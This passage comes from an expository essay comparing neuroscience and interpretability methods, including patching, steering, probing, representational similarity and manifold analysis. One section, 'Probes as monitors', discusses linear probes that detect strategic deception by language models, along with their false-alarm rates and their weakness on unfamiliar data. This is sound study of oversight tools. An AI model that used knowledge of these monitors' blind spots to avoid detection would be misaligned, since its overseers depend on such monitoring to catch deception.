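| Input 1, patched from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in the first activation and by 0 in the second. Copying the position along the patched direction splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each activation. The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores *x*. But the patch leaves the third activation unchanged and affects the output only through the second, which the network never otherwise uses.

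In a reply published in early 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that under Makelov's definition, even intuitive and correct explanations can count as illusions, and that the cases his team had found in real models resulted from how the team trained and evaluated the method. Arithmetic confirms the toy example, so the disagreement is about how often such cases occur in practice. One safeguard is to check whether the patched activations ever occur naturally. In the toy example, the second activation is 2 after patching and 0 at all other times.

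### How unnatural are patched activations?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, made that check systematically. They first proved that swapping single coordinates between natural states must eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the axes. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

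They then examined three common methods in language models: shifting activations by an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. They compared the altered activations with natural ones, using a distance based on how far one cloud of points would have to move to match the other. All three methods moved activations further from the natural ones than natural variation would explain. They also mention experiments in which researchers multiplied a feature by as much as 15.

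Unnatural activations don't necessarily invalidate an experiment. In the toy network above, a researcher can set the first activation to any value without affecting the output, because the rest of the network doesn't use it. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a divergence from natural activations "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways that either produce the expected result by another route or cause changes the test doesn't cover. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the output can still mislead a researcher studying the layers in between.

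They reduced the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations to the training of distributed alignment search. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Christopher Potts worked on both this paper and the 2024 reply to Makelov, so the two sides may disagree less than the earlier exchange suggests. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that the penalty shrinks all divergence without targeting the pernicious part. It describes test cases in which researchers know which interventions are misleading, so they can score methods for detecting them.

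Software for these checks exists, but it has to be used carefully. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations. It flags a patched activation that lies more than 2 units from the mean, using a distance that accounts for correlations. But in *n* dimensions, an ordinary point from this distribution lies about √*n* units from the mean, or about 32 units when *n* is 1,000. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag almost every activation unless the user adjusts for dimension. The library also labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch has a large effect, but a patch that correctly identifies an important component has a large effect too.

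### Do steering studies calibrate their effects?

Newsome's group could describe a current as equivalent to 7.7% of the dots, which compares the intervention with something the animal normally sees. Turner and colleagues had no such unit. They chose the strength by trying values, usually between 3 and 20, and then measured results such as the share of texts with wedding words. A strength of 10 means little by itself because vectors differ in length and activations differ in size between layers.

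A comparable measurement for steering would be fairly easy. Researchers could write prompts that range in small steps from hostile to affectionate, measure how often the model responds warmly to each, and repeat this with the steering vector applied. The shift between the two curves would show how large a change in the prompt has the same effect as the vector. Eric Bigelow and colleagues came close to this in 2025 by modeling steering and examples in the prompt as both adding to a language model's belief in a concept, which in principle lets a researcher express a vector's strength as a number of examples.

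Newsome's group also reported every site they tested, including the 32 without a significant effect. Turner and colleagues used large samples for their main measurements and listed some vectors that failed. But for their showcase, they picked the most compelling of three continuations for each vector and left out one of the twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive.

### Mostly reinvented, and one tool of its own

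Steering is probably a reinvention of stimulation. The procedures are very similar, but Turner and colleagues trace steering to arithmetic on word vectors and to image generators in which adding a direction makes faces smile. Earlier researchers had also altered activations to study networks. Mueller and colleagues see the first hints of the current wave of such work in 2017 and 2018, citing as one example a 2018 study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a classifier to modify a language model's internal states. Penfield and Herbert Jasper had published their book on their stimulation experiments in 1954, and the work in MT dates from 1990.

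Representation engineering borrowed its framing and its recording procedure from neuroscience, only two years after Barack and Krakauer's paper. Concept injection narrowly counts as borrowed too, because it resembles Penfield's method and VentureBeat describes Lindsey as a neuroscientist. The 71-year lag between Penfield's method and concept injection is misleading, since for nearly all of that time no artificial network could answer the question.

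Interpretability researchers arrived at the warning about unnatural activity largely on their own. Makelov described the dormant pathway six years after Jazayeri and Afraz wrote about extraneous ones, and Grant's systematic study appeared eight years after their paper. Its review of earlier work cites no stimulation experiments. By 2022, some researchers had begun to take precautions by replacing activations with values from other real inputs. They can now measure how far an intervention departs from normal activity, which experimenters working on brains seldom can. Calibration was more clearly neglected. Newsome's group had published a method 33 years before Turner's paper, and applying it to a language model would have required little more than a graded set of prompts.

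## Decoding, probing and comparing representations

Researchers in both fields also try to read information from activity without changing it. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and interpretability researchers call it probing. They use a simple formula to predict some property of the input from the responses of many neurons at once. Other methods compare two whole systems by how they respond to the same inputs.

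### Decoding movements and pictures

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for others, so a single neuron gave only a rough idea of where the arm was going. The researchers combined the neurons into a population vector:

*P* = *r*₁*c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*c*ₙ

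Here *c* is an arrow of length 1 in a neuron's preferred direction, and *r* is how far the neuron's firing rate is above or below its average. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and each response equals the cosine of the angle between the movement and the preferred direction. For a movement to the right and 30 degrees upwards, the responses are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows, each multiplied by its neuron's response, add up to (1.73, 1), which points at 30 degrees. But the method needs evenly spread preferences. If twice as many neurons prefer left and right as up and down, the sum is (3.46, 1) and the estimated angle drops to 16 degrees.

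In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues used fMRI to decode what people were looking at. They showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats and everyday objects, split the recordings in half, and checked whether the activity pattern for a category in one half correlated best with the pattern for the same category in the other. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reports that the method could distinguish faces even after Haxby's group excluded the fusiform face area, which others had interpreted as a specialized face module.

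Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong went further in 2005 by training linear classifiers to tell which way a set of stripes was tilted from activity in the primary visual cortex (V1). It is still unclear why this works, since voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that prefer each orientation. Ritchie and colleagues list three rival explanations: each voxel may happen to sample slightly more cells that prefer one orientation, preferences may vary with position in the visual field, or the classifier may rely on responses to the edges of the striped patch.

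### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer in an image network. They compared these probes to thermometers, because a probe measures a layer without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they tested, and it almost never rose from one layer to the next.

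Information theory implies that a layer computed only from the previous layer can't contain more information about the original image than that layer did. Alain and Bengio argued that later layers make the information easier to use. They compared a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it in time to escape. Vision scientists had reached the same view earlier. In 2007 James DiCarlo and David Cox described the visual system as gradually "untangling" its representations until a simple readout can tell objects apart.

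Probes also helped find faults in networks. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

Language researchers began training probes to predict parts of speech, grammatical relations and many other properties from the internal states of language models. The probes were often highly accurate, and many researchers took this to mean that the models had learned grammar.

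### Why decoding is weak evidence of use

The retina contains all the visual information the brain gets about a scene, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could recognize faces from it, but this wouldn't show that the retina itself recognizes faces. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

Many neuroscientists use only linear decoders. Like a linear decoder, a downstream neuron computes something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so if the decoder can extract a piece of information, perhaps the brain can too. Kamitani and Tong cautioned in 2005 that a nonlinear decoder's results might reflect the decoder more than the brain.

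Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders can also mislead. They reject the "decoder's dictum", their name for the principle that decoding information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including side effects that the brain ignores. In one fMRI study, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT, the area that Newsome's group stimulated to bias monkeys' judgements of motion. Yet most cells in MT encode direction, while fewer than half in V1 do.

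Low accuracy can also mislead. In part of the monkey's face-processing system, fMRI decoding failed to distinguish individual faces, although single-neuron recordings showed that the area strongly represents identity.

A better test is whether decoding predicts behaviour. In a study of people judging shapes, researchers could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, but only decoding from the lateral occipital complex depended on whether the person answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues think even this is not enough, because a region's activity may track the information that guides behaviour without being the source of that information.

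The problem of coarse measurement mostly disappears in artificial networks, because a probe can receive exactly the same numbers as the next layer. But classifiers still tend to use any available difference between classes.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn a task by itself, using the network's activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by assigning every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might always have tag 17 and "ran" tag 3. Because the tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. A good probe should do well on real parts of speech and badly on the random tags. They called this difference in accuracy selectivity, a term unrelated to the selectivity of neurons.

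They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The results below are percentages.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made it much better at memorizing. Dropout, the usual precaution, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better, widening the gap between real-task and memorization accuracy from 4.5 to 16.6 points. The results also complicate comparisons between layers. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but word identity is also easier to read from the first layer, so the probe may simply be recognizing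 the words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned how to interpret these scores. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Part of the difficulty, as Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers suggests, is that success on random tags depends on how easily a probe can identify the word as well as on how much it can memorize. The score therefore doesn't measure the probe alone.

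Even a perfect score on this test would show only that the information is in the network and easy to extract, not that the network uses it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a given property to predict words. They removed the property from BERT's final layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until one could do little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

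| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Part-of-speech information clearly mattered, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The drop from 94.1% to 7.1% for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage.

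In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about the ends of phrases lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the model may use phrase boundaries a little after all. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered for prediction. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary results are enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee use.

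Deleting directions removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove properties correlated with the target. To check for this second problem, researchers in one study gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties but only partly for grammatical relations.

### Advice from neuroscience

Hewitt then worked with two researchers at MIT on *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), a short paper that compares the two literatures directly. The paper advises researchers to choose a probe to suit their question. Any decoder, however powerful, can be used to test whether the information is present at all. To test whether later layers could use it, researchers should choose a decoder that resembles what those layers do. A linear decoder is often a reasonable choice, but most steps between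 a language model's layers are nonlinear, as are many computations inside real neurons.

They also recommend encoders, which predict activity from properties of the input instead of the reverse. Suppose phonetic and grammatical features are equally easy to decode from a layer, but the phonetic ones explain much more of the layer's activity. The layer is then probably closer to a phonetic processor. Decoding would not reveal this difference because a decoder discards all activity unrelated to the property it predicts.

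### Decoder weights and activation patterns

After training a decoder, it is tempting to read its weights as a map of where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this can go badly wrong. Suppose one electrode records a signal *s* plus noise *n*, such as a heartbeat, and a second records only the noise:

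*x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*

The best decoder computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *s* exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so both electrodes seem equally important, although the second contains no signal and the decoder uses it only to cancel the noise. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the decoder's weights, which they call a filter, from the activation pattern, which describes how the recordings change when the signal changes. Here the pattern is (1, 0), because raising *s* by 1 raises the first recording by 1 and leaves the second alone. For a single signal, the pattern *a* follows from the weights *w*:

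*a* = Σ*w* / var(*ŝ*)

Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the recordings, and var(*ŝ*) is the variance of the decoder's output. If *s* and *n* are independent with variances 1 and 4, the recordings have variances 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4. The entries of Σ*w* are then 5 − 4 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0. The output has variance 1, so the formula gives (1, 0), as it should.

A decoder can even give its largest weight to an irrelevant channel. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the best decoder gives the second channel twice as much weight. The decoder's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. When there are two conditions, the pattern is the difference between their average recordings, so researchers can compute it without training a decoder. Neuroscientists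 now routinely convert weights into patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, uses the conversion built into the software package MNE-Python.

### The same lesson in steering

Interpretability researchers faced the same choice when they wanted a direction for a concept. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of the language model LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then tried to make the model more truthful by shifting the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting them along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better than shifting them along the probe's weights. They measured each shift in standard deviations of the head's normal activity, which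 is easier to interpret than the arbitrary units of many other steering studies.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained why the usual probe, logistic regression, can find the wrong direction for truth. If a second feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce interference from that feature. They recommended the difference of means, *θ*, which classified statements about as well and had more effect on the model's answers. For new data resembling the training data, they multiplied *θ* by the inverse of the covariance matrix to get a better classifier. This essentially reverses Haufe's conversion, turning a pattern into a filter.

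Neither group seems to have known that. Li and colleagues relate the difference of means to a technique from deep learning when they introduce the two candidates. Marks and Tegmark cite Ronald Fisher's 1936 work on classification and research on superposition in their derivation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the difference of means had the most influence on a model's output, and compared its result with those of Marks and Tegmark and of Zou's group.

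Haufe's example helps explain the advantage. Suppose a network contains *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one part of it estimates *s* as *x*₁ − *x*₂ while another reads the noise *n* from *x*₂. Adding (1, 0) raises the estimate of *s* by 1 and leaves the estimate of *n* unchanged. Steering along the weights, by adding (1, −1), raises the estimate of *s* by 2 but also lowers the estimate of *n* by 1, even though only *s* was meant to change.

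The weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements about cities and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For the same statements with "not" added, it was −0.63. A direction from the plain statements alone might therefore partly represent how likely the text is. Training on both versions should reduce this problem.

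Other researchers did learn of the distinction from neuroscience. Sven Dähne, one of Haufe's co-authors, helped Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues apply it to explanations of image classifiers in 2017. Been Kim also worked on that paper, but later that year she and others introduced concept activation vectors, directions for concepts such as "striped", which they took from classifier weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues corrected this in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), citing both Haufe's neuroimaging work and the 2017 paper. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, so that they knew the true direction. The patterns matched that direction better than classifier weights did in every layer they tested, although the weights separated the images better.

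The confusion persists in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which treats the difference of means and a linear classifier's weights as two ways of finding the "truth direction", although they generally give different directions.

### Probes as monitors

Haufe and colleagues contrasted the surgeon with a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface. The patient needs accurate decoding and has no reason to care what the weights mean. Companies that use probes to monitor AI systems are mostly in the patient's position, because a probe that detects dangerous requests is useful even if the model never uses the information the probe picks up.

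In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. They considered this promising but not enough for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

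Probes also need very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Alex McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that probes could detect high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models could, with roughly a millionth of the computation. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that its work had informed the use of probes against misuse in Gemini products. Probes trained on short texts had often failed on long ones, so the team developed new designs. The same month, Anthropic described a system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers to block dangerous requests.

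Whether a model uses the information still matters if the monitor has to work in unfamiliar situations. A probe that relies on an accidental clue may fail when the clue is missing, and nobody can collect many real examples of a model deceiving its developers. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the old criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to newer work with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Those criticisms apply most strongly to probes used to explain a model. For monitoring, it is more important to test whether the probe works on data unlike its training data.

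### Comparing whole representations

A decoder needs a property to predict. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini presented in 2008, needs only a set of stimuli. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the system's two responses are, commonly as

*d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ is the pattern of activity for stimulus *i*. The results form a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The researchers make a second table for another system and correlate the two. They don't have to match neurons to voxels, since both tables refer to the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte's group used the method that year to compare monkeys and people looking at the same 92 pictures, which makes 4,186 pairs. Recordings from single cells in the monkeys and fMRI in people gave similar tables, and both separated living from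 non-living things.

Interpretability researchers have a similar need, because two networks trained from different random weights have no matching neurons. In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which discards each layer's low-variance directions, usually keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies Hotelling's canonical correlation analysis. They used it to compare a network during training with its finished version and found that early layers settled first.

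In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google showed that canonical correlation can't distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. They proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

In the linear version, *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first system's responses to inputs *i* and *j*, after subtracting each neuron's average response. *L*ᵢⱼ is the same for the second system. A score of 1 means the tables *K* and *L* are proportional. Kornblith's group tested the measures on networks that differed only in their random starting weights, where each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. CKA identified the right layer more than 99% of the time, while the measures based on canonical correlation usually failed.

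The measures disagree partly because they test for different things. Suppose two systems represent the same two unrelated properties, A and B. In the first system, A has variance 9 and B has variance 1, and in the second these variances are swapped.

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 85% of the variance | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 |

With the higher threshold, SVCCA keeps both properties and finds a perfect match. With the lower threshold, it keeps only A from the first system and only B from the second. CKA gives (9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (9² + 1²), or about 0.22, because it accounts for how prominent each property is.

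In 2024 the neuroscientist Alex Williams proved that CKA and representational similarity analysis are nearly the same method. The squared distance between two responses is

‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² = ‖*x*ᵢ‖² + ‖*x*ⱼ‖² − 2*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ

Subtracting the row and column averages from a table of these distances removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the table *K*. The factor −2 cancels when researchers compare two such tables, so the result is exactly linear CKA. In practice the two methods often give different numbers, because neuroscientists tend to use other distances and skip the subtraction. Canonical correlation is also related to these methods. If researchers first rescale both systems so that every direction has the same variance, CKA gives 1 in the example above.

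### When CKA fails

CKA can be close to 1 for two systems that have nothing in common. If *p* neurons in each system respond to *n* inputs with independent random noise, the score is about *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.99 with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs. In such a large space, all the responses are about equally far apart, so the two systems' tables of pairwise similarities look alike. Alex Murphy and colleagues warned in 2024 that this bias affects comparisons between brains and networks, which often involve few stimuli, and recommended a corrected version.

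The measure also depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1. Deleting all ten lowers the layer's similarity to the original only from 1 to 0.9995, even if the network needs the information they carry. In 2021 Frances Ding and colleagues found this kind of insensitivity in real language models. They could delete most of a layer's principal components before its CKA similarity to the original fell as low as the similarity between two training runs.

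CKA can also be too sensitive. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a small number of data points could change the score drastically while the network behaved almost the same. Neuroscience's similarity measures have related problems. Lindsay cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks in which similarity scores partly reflected features unrelated to what the networks computed. A high or low score is therefore a reason to examine two systems more closely, preferably with a second measure and many more inputs.

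### Reinvented probes and borrowed similarity measures

Probing looks like a reinvention. The procedure closely matches fMRI decoding, but neither Alain and Bengio nor Hewitt and Liang cite any neuroscience. Ivanova and colleagues write that the idea originated in neuroscience and that several groups later introduced it to AI. They are right about the order, but that doesn't establish that those groups got the idea from neuroscience. David Cox and Robert Savoy trained classifiers on fMRI patterns in 2003, 13 years before the first probes of network layers in 2016. The gap is eight years if one counts a 2011 study by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, which Alain and Bengio name as a forerunner. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote that study, also worked on brain-computer interfaces, so there may have been a link to neuroscience after all.

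Hewitt and Liang's warning about powerful probes came 14 years after Kamitani and Tong's, but only three years after probes of network layers appeared. Kindermans and Dähne borrowed the warning about weights within four years of its publication, and Pahde's group applied it to concept vectors after nine, but steering researchers worked it out again after ten. The warning about weights is one of the clearer cases of neglect, since the correction takes one line of arithmetic and was already in print when Kim's group introduced concept vectors.

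Kornblith's group borrowed the idea of comparing similarity tables. Their paper cites Kriegeskorte's, and Kornblith had earlier published on the visual system of monkeys. The lag was 11 years, one less than the 12-year upper limit given earlier for representational similarity analysis. SVCCA came from statistics. But researchers studying artificial networks were not behind neuroscientists on the basic idea. In 2000, eight years before Kriegeskorte's paper, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared artificial networks by correlating the distances between their internal states.

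## Dynamics, geometry and wiring: methods taken up late or little

Probes and similarity measures mostly treat activity as a set of snapshots. Neuroscientists also study how activity changes over time, what shapes it traces and how neurons are wired together. Interpretability researchers took up these approaches late or only in part, sometimes for good reasons.

### Fixed points and line attractors

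A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *h* is the state, *x* is the current word, and *F* is the same function at every step. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak, who had both worked in neuroscience departments or programmes, described a way to reverse-engineer such networks in *Opening the Black Box*. They looked for fixed points, which are states the network would stay in if it received no further input. To find them, researchers start from many different states and adjust each one to minimize

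*q* = ‖*h* − *F*(*h*, 0)‖² / *N*

where *N* is the number of units. If *q* reaches zero, *h* is a fixed point. If *q* is merely small, *h* is a slow point, where the state changes only gradually. Near either kind of point, a linear approximation describes the network well, and linear systems are much easier to analyse. One of their test networks was a three-bit flip-flop, a memory that holds three binary values until an input changes one of them.

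Fixed points can also form a line. Suppose a network has two units, and at each step the first adds any input to its value while the second halves its value. Without input, the state (3, 4) moves to (3, 2), then (3, 1), and approaches (3, 0). Every state (*a*, 0) is a fixed point, so the network can rest anywhere on this line, and the halving returns it to the line after a disturbance. Such a line attractor can store one number. In the 1990s, neuroscientists proposed one to explain how the brain holds the eyes still.

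In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found the same mechanism in networks that judge whether a review is favourable. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. In their main example, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the network's state, and about 500 fixed points lay roughly along a curve. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

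The linear approximation also shows how long a word affects the network. If a disturbance in some direction is multiplied by *λ* with each new word, it fades over about 1/|ln *λ*| words. With *λ* = 0.999 that is about 1,000 words, and 84% of the disturbance remains after 175 words, the average length of a review in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main dataset. With *λ* = 0.99 only 17% remains. They found one direction with a memory of about 1,000 words and two with about 100. Disturbances in the other directions faded faster. To a first approximation, the network was adding up the evidence from each word.

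Adding up the sentiment of individual words can't capture how "not" changes the meaning of "good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) therefore studied a toy task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network again had a line attractor, and the effects of these two words faded along other directions.

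Sussillo, one of the method's inventors, applied it to language himself in the 2019 paper, which he co-wrote at Google Brain. Others in machine learning could have heard of the method too, since the 2013 paper lists Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, as the person who communicated it to the journal.

Transformers then replaced recurrent networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that early studies of language models dealt mainly with recurrent designs, and that the circuits researchers turned to language only in 2021, when transformers already dominated. A transformer has no single state carried from word to word, because its attention heads can draw directly on any earlier word. Its layers also usually have different weights, so it doesn't apply one function *F* repeatedly. Researchers therefore had mostly good reason to set fixed-point analysis aside for transformers.

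The method remains useful for recurrent networks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) draws on the finding that networks sorting texts into *N* categories accumulate evidence on a shape with *N* − 1 dimensions, such as a line for two categories or a triangle for three.

### Days of the week on a circle

The shape of a neural manifold, the region that natural brain activity fills, can show how a population of neurons carries out a task. He and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which activity first built up along a line and then began to rotate.

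Interpretability researchers concentrated on single directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which sparse autoencoders assume, each feature has one direction and varies only in strength. This fits some concepts badly. For example, a line from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined a feature as needing more than one dimension if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A feature whose values lie on a circle meets both conditions. If *x*² + *y*² = 1 and *x* is 0.6, *y* can only be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates depend on each other, and both are usually nonzero.

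Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. An autoencoder can only approximate a circle by learning many neighbouring directions, so they grouped similar directions and plotted the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 in their statistical tests.

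To see whether models use the circles, they gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 31 of 49 such problems with days and 125 of 144 with months. The researchers then assigned day number *α* to the point

(cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7))

and moved the model's activations from one day's point to another's, setting everything else at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that word. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems although it has the circles too, so a neat shape doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

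Even models that can do the sums may not do them by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues which found that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because the circle could represent the starting day while other components do the arithmetic.

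Engels and colleagues had also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Times of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from times of day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by at most about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

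The space between the days did not represent uncertainty either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved inwards along the line from one day to the centre, without crossing towards the other day. When the researchers moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They measured this sensitivity with a Jacobian, the table of derivatives that also gives the linear approximation near a fixed point, but took it across layers instead of time. The result looks more like seven stable states than a line attractor.

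Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural states. Weekdays are also discrete, and a continuous property such as colour may behave differently. But their results show that it is risky to draw a smooth curve through a few points and assume that every position on it means something.

### How Claude knows when a line is full

A better case for a continuous curve came from Anthropic in October 2025, when Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of numbers standing for words and word fragments. In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should start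 a new line. If the next word were "tin", it should continue on the same line.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that tracked the number of characters so far in the line. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features. Ten features each responded to a particular range of the character count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. They compare these features with place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered in the rat hippocampus in 1971. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot. The widening also resembles how brains represent numbers.

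The ten features were pieces of a single curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. Removing these dimensions affected the model's predictions much more at line breaks than elsewhere. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another could make the model break the line or continue it.

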